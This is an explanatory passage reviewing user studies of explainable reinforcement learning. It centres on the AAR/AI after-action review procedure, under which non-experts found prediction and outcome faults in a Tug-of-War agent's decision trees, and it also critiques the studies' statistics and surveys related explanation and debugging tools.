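The agent's bottom Nexus began to lose health at decision 13, and the agent lost the game. Jane noticed the agent's odd choice to buy for the top lane partly because she had committed to an answer first. If she had only watched the replay, that choice might have looked sensible. Her diagnosis is still an interpretation, since the tree shows high estimates for both lanes but not that the agent noticed a threat and misjudged it. The researchers wrote the scenario knowing what there was to find, so it shows the procedure at its best.

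### Eleven people think aloud

Mai and colleagues recruited 11 Oregon State students who knew RTS games but had never taken an AI class. Fewer than half had played such games for ten hours or more. Each student met one-on-one with a researcher for up to two hours and received $20. After a tutorial of about half an hour, the students reviewed every third decision and the last one in a 22-decision game, and talked through their reasoning. The explanations were tree diagrams on paper that showed the agent's four best purchases and the enemy's four best replies to the top purchase, then the same for the next round.

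Most participants said the questions helped them. One said the procedure had "directed me towards what I should be paying attention to", and others called it organized or logical. Only one person found it unhelpful, because they thought their gaming experience had already taught them enough about the agent. Some found the questions repetitive, and one felt no need for written notes because they could remember what had happened.

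The researchers sorted what people said into 750 statements, using Lim and Dey's types of explanation and the label for judgements that Dodge and colleagues had added in the commentator study. These were the two most common types for each question:

| Question | Statements | Most common | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen? | 122 | What could happen (58%) | Inputs (20%) |
| What happened? | 186 | Outputs (40%) | Inputs (28%) |
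| Why did the rounds go as they did? | 131 | Why (24%) | How the agent works in general (24%) |
| Why did the AI do what it did? (with the explanation) | 197 | Inputs (30%) | Why (28%) |
| What would you change? | 114 | How to play (49%) | Inputs (33%) |

Mai and colleagues consider this variety a strength of AAR/AI, because different perspectives are useful for solving problems. Some of the variety, however, follows from the wording of the questions. People asked what should happen will naturally talk about what could happen, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that this is an almost exact match. The result does show that participants followed the questions rather than giving the same kind of answer each time. In the earlier StarCraft studies, by contrast, commentators and players rarely raised "why" at all, so asking assessors to think about reasons apparently gets them to do it.

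The explanation didn't clearly make people talk more about how the agent works. Statements of that kind made up 24% of the answers to the first "why" question, before participants saw the tree, and 14% of the answers to the second, when they had it in front of them. The tree may not have caused the drop, because the first question is about the rounds and the second is about the AI. The two researchers who labelled the statements agreed 76% of the time on a shared sample, slightly below the 80% that the group considers good.

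Mai and colleagues judged how deeply people understood the agent using Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning from remembering facts (level 1) to evaluating (level 5) and creating new points of view (level 6). All 11 participants reached level 5 at least once, and all but one reached level 6. However, the procedure practically requires level 5, because it includes the question of whether the assessor would let the AI decide. The levels also don't measure whether a statement is true. One example of level 6 is a participant's forecast that the enemy would invest in banelings and the agent in marines, with no indication of whether they did.

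Some participants were clearly wrong about how the agent made decisions. One felt "certain" that it was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom Nexus, and another saw a game plan that went back to the beginning. The agent only ever looked two rounds ahead, so the tree couldn't have shown such a plan. They may have described the agent's behaviour quite well, because a series of short-sighted choices can look like a strategy, but their claims about how it decides went beyond anything in the explanation.

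### What people wanted from the tree

Seven participants liked the size of the tree, three wanted a larger one and one wanted a smaller one. One of the three asked for "all the possible actions and all possible outcomes", which would have been far too much to print. Another wanted to see the worst purchase as well as the best ones, which is sensible when assessing an agent, because an agent that can't recognise a terrible move is probably unreliable.

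Other participants wanted to know where the chances of winning came from. The tree can show how minimax passes a value upwards, but it doesn't explain the values at the bottom, which come from a neural network. Mai and colleagues compare these values to axioms and the agent's choices to theorems derived from them. One participant accepted the values and reasoned that the agent chose the options with the higher scores. Two others who knew RTS games well were especially critical of the agent's decisions, and one complained that the agent rated a baneling above a marine when "there's clearly a better answer".

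The reward bars in the tank game have a similar limit. Both displays show how the agent uses its estimates to make its choice, but people have to trust that the estimates are right.

### Hiding the agent's predictions

For the second study, Dodge and colleagues turned the tree into interactive software and recruited 22 students, in two groups of 11. The model-based group could see the agent's predictions of the next rounds, while the model-free group saw only the current state and the value of each possible purchase. Both groups watched the same agent play the same game, but the researchers cut off the lower part of the tree for the model-free group. The study therefore compares a fuller explanation with a shorter one. It can't test the idea that prompted the new agent, which was that a model-based agent is easier to understand than a model-free one.

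Participants worked in groups of up to five and wrote their answers instead of thinking aloud. They reviewed seven decisions that had strongly affected the game, which the Friendly agent won at decision 37. For each of the seven, they had four minutes to make predictions, two to study the explanation and four to answer questions.

The researchers picked out answers that clearly drew on the explanation and sorted them into three kinds:

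| Kind of statement | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: reads something off the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference: draws a conclusion about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report: points out a flaw, or finds the explanation confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

The model-based group had more to look at, so it isn't surprising that they made more observations. A few talkative people could also account for much of the difference in totals. The number of people who made such statements is more informative than the total. Ten of the 11 model-based participants made at least one, compared with five of the 11 in the other group. Chance alone would give the model-based group a lead that large about one time in 30.

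The bug reports also differed in content. In all four of its reports, the model-free group disagreed with the agent's strategy, as in "Why didn't AI use all remaining resources?" The model-based group sometimes did this too, but they also compared the agent's predictions with what happened next. One wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." Another noticed that the agent had strengthened the bottom lane against an attack that came in the top lane.

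Dodge and colleagues think the main strength of model-based explanations is that people could use them to show that the agent's predictions were false. Participants without the predictions couldn't have done so, however well they understood the game. But the examples the researchers quote come from only three of the 11 model-based participants, so most may not have used the tree in this way.

A prediction can also turn out false without any fault in the agent. The tree showed the enemy purchase that the agent rated most damaging, and an enemy that buys something else may just have played worse than the agent predicted. An estimated 70% chance of winning can be reasonable even if the agent loses. Other errors are faults, such as Tabatabai and colleagues' example of a tree that predicts a rise in a Nexus's health, which the rules make impossible.

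In the 21 usable screen recordings, ten participants used the interactive features only to move the tree around and zoom in or out. Others added purchases to compare, and some of the model-based group opened up the futures of the second- and third-best options. If explanations are available only on demand, many people may never see more than the software shows them at the start.

Fifteen participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The model-free group had less information to deal with, but its median ratings were higher for mental demand (14.5 against 11) and effort (15.5 against 13). The model-based group reported more frustration (9 against 3). With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the assumption that a longer explanation must be more demanding.

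Because everyone in both studies used AAR/AI, neither can show that the procedure helped. Participants' praise for it is weak evidence, since people can find a routine orderly without learning more from it. The researchers also didn't check how accurate participants' mental models were. They asked for predictions throughout but don't report how many were right, although one participant said that the tree made predicting "easier". The tank experiment used a different game, agent and explanation as well as a different procedure, so comparing it with these studies can't isolate the effect of the review. The group later tested the procedure directly in a 65-person comparison with and without AAR/AI.

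### Review tools since 2021

In the early studies, the researchers chose which decisions to review. Outside a laboratory, assessors have to find the important decisions themselves, and players who watched full StarCraft games often failed to do so. The tool by Tabatabai and colleagues therefore starts the review with the whole game. Charts show the health of each Nexus, the troops in each lane and the agent's estimated chances of winning, and the user records on a form which moments look worth investigating. Jane picked decision 11 because the enemy's forces in the bottom lane began to grow at that point.

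She then finds a stranger problem at decision 13, where two purchases differ by a single marine but the agent gives one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. Jane blames the network that predicts the next state, but the network that scores the final states could just as well be at fault. She could check by comparing the two predicted futures. If they look almost the same, the scoring network is more likely at fault. XAITK presents a video of the tool as a demonstration that a review procedure makes the tool more useful, but a worked example can't establish that.

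Dodge, Anderson and colleagues adapted AAR/AI to compare several agents in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (2022). Ten participants reviewed whole games of a generalized tic-tac-toe and ranked six agents. The researchers had created these "mutants" by altering an agent in controlled ways, much as software engineers plant errors in a program to see whether their tests catch them. The rankings had a right answer, so the researchers could check whether participants' judgements were correct, which the two Tug-of-War studies didn't do. Participants ranked the agents well overall but needed more revealing explanations to tell similar ones apart. Tic-tac-toe is much simpler than an RTS game, and ten people are too few to say how well most people would do.

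Other developers have put different explanations into a review. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes a StarCraft II map on which a person or an AI commands a squad of marines defending a base. Afterwards, the user reads sentences about what would have changed the AI's decision, for instance that it would have moved to location A3 if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen. The causal model behind these sentences was over 99% accurate on new data, but this doesn't show that people who read the sentences understand the AI.

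Kitware developed the software platform *MIXTAPE* with Penn State University, using US Army funding. It combines review tools with reward decomposition for teams of agents, including teams that play StarCraft II. It can also group agents by their internal activity to show when they coordinate. Kitware describes user studies as part of its development process but gives no results from them.

Kitware is also exploring whether language models could write after-action reviews automatically. This would save a lot of time, since the students in the first study spent about 50 minutes on eight decisions. But Dodge and colleagues think that people learn about an agent largely by predicting its moves and explaining them to themselves, and someone who reads a finished review does neither.

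## A controlled test of after-action review: finding the agent's faults

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 people working with and without AAR/AI, a comparison the think-aloud studies hadn't made. Participants also had to find known errors in the agent's reasoning, so their answers could be checked.

The researchers call such an error a fault, and distinguish it from a failure, which is a bad decision that an onlooker can see. Both terms come from software engineering. An agent with a fault can still choose well, either by luck or because the error affects an option it would have rejected anyway. Someone who only watches the game would miss that fault, and might then rely on the agent in a situation where the fault does harm.

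### The same explanation for both groups

Participants had at least ten hours of experience with RTS games and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. Their median age was 24. Because of the pandemic, they took part over Zoom, in two-hour sessions of up to seven people. A coin flip decided who used AAR/AI, with 33 people in that group and 32 in the other.

All participants watched the same game of Tug-of-War and saw the same explanations of the agent from the think-aloud studies. The researchers told them beforehand that the agent would lose, and asked them to find "problems" in what it did. The researchers gave examples in a tutorial but didn't define the word, and told participants that anything they considered a problem was one.

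The game stopped at decisions 8 and 15. Participants had between 10 and 40 minutes for each, and the two groups worked through them differently:

| Stage | Without AAR/AI | With AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | Predict what the agent will buy | Predict what the agent will buy |
| After the round | What did the agent do? | What did it do, why, and what would you change? |
| For each problem in the explanation | Mark it and describe it | Mark it, say what is wrong, why, and what you would change, and label it if you like |
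| Order of search | Any | Finish one row of the explanation before starting another |

The explanation tree showed five of the 20 purchases the agent had considered: the best two, the middle one and the worst two. Bars divided the agent's estimated chance of winning among eight possible endings, because each of the four bases could either be destroyed or have the lowest health when time ran out.

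### Ten faults in the tree

The researchers wrote scripts to search the agent's trees for predictions that had to be wrong, such as a base that regains health, and then checked the results by hand. They chose ten errors, five at each decision. Half were in predicting the game's next state, and half were in estimating who would win from a given state.

One prediction error at decision 8 was that the predicted next state showed two enemy immortals in the bottom lane. The enemy could have only one by the next round, because it had just bought its first building for producing them. A participant could find this fault in a single picture of the game by comparing the number of these buildings with the number of immortals.

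To find one of the outcome errors at the same decision, participants had to compare two rows. In one, the agent buys a building for one marine in the second round and predicts a better than 99% chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base. In the next, it buys two such buildings and predicts a 0.1% chance of winning, because it expects to lose its own bottom base. One more marine can't plausibly turn an almost certain win into an almost certain defeat.

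This second fault probably didn't affect the agent's decision. The agent assumes it will make its best purchase in the second round, so it would ignore the row with 0.1% and use the one with 99%. A wrongly high estimate is more dangerous, and another fault at decision 8 was of this kind. The agent still expected to win even though its own base had no health left, which means it had lost.

All ten faults occurred naturally in the trained agent, but people in pilot tests rarely found them, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten by editing the numbers in the tree. In one case they showed 21 marines where the agent's buildings could have produced at most four. In the two-marine example, they changed a predicted win into a predicted loss. Tabatabai and colleagues found that the trained agent does make errors like this without such edits, but participants were partly looking for errors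 that the researchers had made more obvious.

### How the scoring worked

Recall is normally the share of the faults that a person found, and precision is the share of their reports that were right. Khanna and colleagues adapted both because people could point to the right place without explaining what was wrong with it, or report the same fault several times. They gave one point for marking a fault's location, one for describing it or half a point for a partial description, and nothing more for reporting the same fault again.

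Suppose that a participant files six reports:

| Report | Location | Description | New points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two immortals, fully described | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The two-marine row, partly described | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The two immortals again | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three reports that match none of the ten faults | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.5 |

Ten faults at two points each make 20 points, so recall is 3.5 ÷ 20, or 17.5%. Six reports could have earned up to 12 points, so precision is 3.5 ÷ 12, or 29%. Half of this person's reports were about real faults, but the repeat and the incomplete description lower the precision below 50%.

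Precision also depends on the list of ten. Participants who complained about a bad strategic choice were doing what the researchers had asked, but their complaints counted as misses. The published precision is therefore a conservative estimate of how often participants' complaints were valid.

### Results

These are the averages for each group:

| Measure | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
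| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 | < .0001 |
| Recall, all faults | 0.233 | 0.080 | < .0001 |
| Recall, next-state faults | 0.258 | 0.086 | < .001 |
| Recall, outcome faults | 0.208 | 0.075 | .0035 |
| Precision, all faults | 0.179 | 0.116 | .046 |

Participants who used AAR/AI had much higher recall (d = 1.12). On average, they scored the equivalent of 2.3 fully described faults, compared with 0.8 for participants without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.9 to 2.2 faults, and even the low end would be a useful improvement.

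The evidence for better precision is much weaker. The effect is medium-sized (d = 0.51), but the confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 12 percentage points, and the difference was not significant for either type of fault alone. It is safer to conclude that people with AAR/AI reported twice as many problems without becoming less accurate. That is still a good result, because people who report more by lowering their standards usually make more mistakes.

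If the AAR/AI group had filed its 13.2 reports but earned only as many points per report as the other group, its recall would have been about 0.17. By this estimate, filing more reports accounts for a little over half of the gap in recall, and earning more points per report accounts for the rest.

### "Almost six times as likely"

Khanna and colleagues write that people with AAR/AI were, on average, "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 5.9. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so they grow faster than the probability itself.

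Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault. The odds of finding it are 40 to 60 (0.67) in the first group and 10 to 90 (0.11) in the second, so the first group's odds are six times as high. But its percentage is only four times as high, and most readers would take "six times as likely" to mean six times the percentage.

Average recall differed by a factor of 2.9, which is a better summary of what people gained than the published figure. Treating the two averages as probabilities gives an odds ratio of only about 3.5. The published figure is probably higher because it averages the ratios for separate faults, so a few very large ones can raise it a lot, or because it counts a partly credited fault as found.

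A larger share of the AAR/AI group found each of the ten faults, so the advantage isn't due to just one or two of them. The odds ratio is undefined for one fault because nobody without AAR/AI found it. This was also the only fault that the researchers hadn't exaggerated. In three rows, both sides made the same purchases for the top lane, but the prediction in one row had one fewer marine there than in the others. One fault isn't enough to support a conclusion, but it suggests that people might find few of the agent's faults when they aren't exaggerated.

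### What caused the difference?

The study randomly assigned participants to use AAR/AI or not, so the procedure as a whole very likely caused the gain in recall. But because the study tested all parts of the procedure together, we can't tell which ones mattered.

Both groups, including the one "without AAR/AI", completed the first four of AAR/AI's seven steps: they learned the rules, learned the agent's objective, predicted its purchase and then described what it had done. Both could therefore compare what they had expected with what happened. In their retrospective, Dodge and colleagues think that predicting first kept people active, but acknowledge that they never isolated its effect. Prediction can't explain the difference between the groups in this study, because both did it.

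The AAR/AI group also had the questions about why and what to change, the labels, and the rule about finishing each row. The rule seems to me the most underrated of these candidates.

AAR/AI makes people search the whole tree in order, whereas people without it could skip any row. The researchers had noticed in pilot tests that AAR/AI seemed to make people search more consistently, and they added the labels to encourage this, citing research on security screening. If systematic searching is what helped, telling people to check every row might work nearly as well as the full procedure.

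The rule may also have raised the number of reports directly. Five purchases at each of two decisions made ten main rows, and the AAR/AI participant with the fewest reports filed nine. Some people may have felt that they had to enter something for every row. Consistent with this, 70 labels indicated that the marked spot was not a problem after all, and six indicated that the participant had run out of time. These labels could account for a noticeable share of the AAR/AI group's roughly 435 reports, but the article doesn't specify whether they counted towards the totals. If they did, they inflated the number of problems reported and made the group's precision look worse than it was.

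The scoring may also have favoured the AAR/AI group. Its members answered three questions about each problem, which gave them more chances to mention whatever earned the point for description. When someone's marks on the tree were ambiguous, the researchers also looked for the location in the written answer. Two people might therefore have noticed the same fault but received different scores because one had to write more about it. The two researchers who did the scoring agreed on 80.6% of a shared sample, but that doesn't rule out a bias that affected them both.

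An experiment could separate these causes by giving one group only the row rule, another only the extra questions, and a third the whole package.

Both groups also missed most of the faults. Khanna and colleagues attribute this partly to the two-hour limit, and suspect that participants would have scored differently if they had known what counted as a problem. The researchers had even made the search easier by cutting the tree down to parts that contained known faults. In ordinary use, an assessor would have to search a much larger tree for subtler errors, without knowing whether there were any.

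### Labels

AAR/AI participants could label each problem however they wanted. The most common labels described the game, such as "nexus randomly dies", or the AI, such as "overestimation of ability", with more than 120 labels of each kind. Other labels included "problem2", "first row" and "bored".

People who used labels about AI tended to find more faults (the correlation with total score was 0.54), as did those who used labels about counting or arithmetic (0.50) or the game (0.46). The other kinds of label had small negative correlations with the score. One participant with a label about the enemy's base noticed that the base's health was low in one state and full in the next, which the rules don't allow. Another used the label "number" for a tree that had nine marines in total but showed only six on the battlefield.

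Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling may have helped people see a pattern behind several errors. It is equally possible that people who understood an error could name it sensibly, while those who didn't wrote "cant understand". People who filed more reports also had more chances both to use these labels and to score points. Only one group of 33 people had labels, so the true correlations could be anywhere from weak to strong.

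A sensible-sounding label doesn't guarantee a real fault either. One participant reported an "action-prediction incompatibility" because the agent's estimated chance of winning stayed at 98% after it added a baneling. But the estimate may have been reasonable, since it had little room to rise.

### Time and workload

The AAR/AI group spent significantly longer on both decisions (p = .025 and .013). Khanna and colleagues don't report the average times, so we can't calculate how many faults each group found per minute. The procedure may work partly by making people search longer, since people with more questions to answer will look harder. But people without AAR/AI might have caught up if something else had kept them at the task for as long.

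The researchers expected the extra steps to feel like more work, because the reward bars in the tank experiment had raised people's ratings of mental demand. But they found no significant difference on any of the five NASA-TLX scales they used (p-values from .13 to .88). They left out the physical demand scale because the study was online.

This doesn't show that AAR/AI adds no workload. Fourteen people didn't complete the questionnaire, eight of them from the AAR/AI group, which left 25 people in that group and 26 in the other. With groups that small, a test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The published test for time pressure implies a difference of about 0.4, and a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. The people who didn't complete the questionnaire may also have been the most tired or short of time.

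### Finding faults and predicting moves

Fault finding tests a mental model differently from the prediction task in the tank experiment. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue that every such test depends on an idea of what understanding is. Prediction tasks are based on the idea that people understand an agent if they can predict what it will do. Rachum and colleagues prefer the idea that people understand a mechanism if they can fix it when it breaks.

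Participants in the AAR/AI experiment only had to find faults, not fix them, and this may require less understanding of the agent than it appears to. To notice that the agent predicts two immortals where there can be only one, a person needs only to know the rules of the game and count the immortals. They don't need to know how the agent uses its predictions, so they might be no better than anyone else at guessing its next purchase. Someone else might predict the purchases well after watching a few rounds but never notice that the future the agent predicts is impossible.

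The two skills would overlap more if participants also had to say what a fault leads to. For the row with a 0.1% chance of winning, they could say whether correcting the estimate would change what the agent buys. To answer, they would have to know that the agent picks the best of its own options.

Participants in both groups predicted the agent's purchases at the two decisions, but Khanna and colleagues don't report how often they were right, so the study can't show whether people who found more faults also predicted better. Two predictions per person would have been too few to tell anyway. Dodge and colleagues argue that the measure should depend on what people are supposed to learn. On that view, finding faults is the right test for someone who has to decide when an agent is safe to rely on, even if it is a poor measure of how well they can anticipate its moves. But participants didn't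 make that decision in the experiment, so it is only an assumption that finding more faults would lead to better decisions about when to rely on the agent.

How well people find faults also depends heavily on the kind of fault. Rachum and colleagues cite a study by Olson and colleagues of an agent that played Space Invaders but couldn't see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw how the game would have to differ for the agent to act differently. This single flaw affected everything the agent did, which made it much easier to notice than ten separate errors in a tree.

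Rachum and colleagues propose scoring repairs instead of marking descriptions. A language model would receive a deliberately broken RL agent and one explanation method, and try to repair the agent. The score would be how well the repaired agent performs compared with agents repaired without any explanation. They have published only the plan, and acknowledge that what helps a language model may not help a person.

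### After-action review in human-AI teams

The 2025 paper by Gu and colleagues on human-AI teams presents software and a plan for an experiment. It has no participants or results, so it is not a second test of after-action review and neither supports nor contradicts the finding about faults.

In their Minecraft task, a person and an agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. One version of the agent follows a fixed decision tree and can fetch materials but not place blocks. The other uses a language model and takes instructions in ordinary language.

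Afterwards, the person replays the game from both players' points of view, using a timeline that marks events such as the agent's decisions, and asks GPT-4 questions. In the researchers' example, the agent keeps chopping wood although its partner already has enough, and the person asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in. GPT-4 answers from a log of the game and a description of the agent, without seeing the video. People have much more freedom than with the fixed questions of AAR/AI, but GPT-4 can introduce errors of its own. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate.

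The researchers propose an experiment in which people would build three houses, with or without the review tool after each one. They would measure how well and how smoothly the team worked. They might also add random errors to the agent's perception, decisions or actions, and see whether people could work out why it was behaving oddly. That last part would be most like the Tug-of-War study, but it would test a replay and a chatbot together, so, as in that study, it would be hard to separate the effects of each component.

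### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

The Tug-of-War study still seems to be the only controlled test of AAR/AI. Later experiments have asked people to find an agent's faults, but they compare explanations or debugging tools rather than review procedures.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated world because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to choose the object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations. Those who also saw pictures of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly understood the agent significantly better. This task was easier than searching a tree for an unknown number of errors, because participants knew that there was exactly one cause and that it was among the options.

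*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a study of 13 graduate students who looked for the event that made an agent change its behaviour. Some used a tool called ASQ-IT to search for particular kinds of behaviour, while others watched a fixed selection of clips. Rachum and colleagues, who include one of the tool's designers, report that searching helped people identify faulty behaviour. All the students had taken a course in AI or machine learning, so the result may not apply to the people in the Oregon State studies.

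*AgentStepper* (2026), a study of debugging tools for software-writing agents, measured both understanding and fault finding. The success rate for finding faults in the agent's program was 60% with a tool for stepping through the agent's actions and 17% with conventional tools. Scores for interpreting those actions hardly differed, at 67% and 64%. With only 12 participants, the exact figures mean little, but the contrast is another reason not to substitute one measure of understanding for another.
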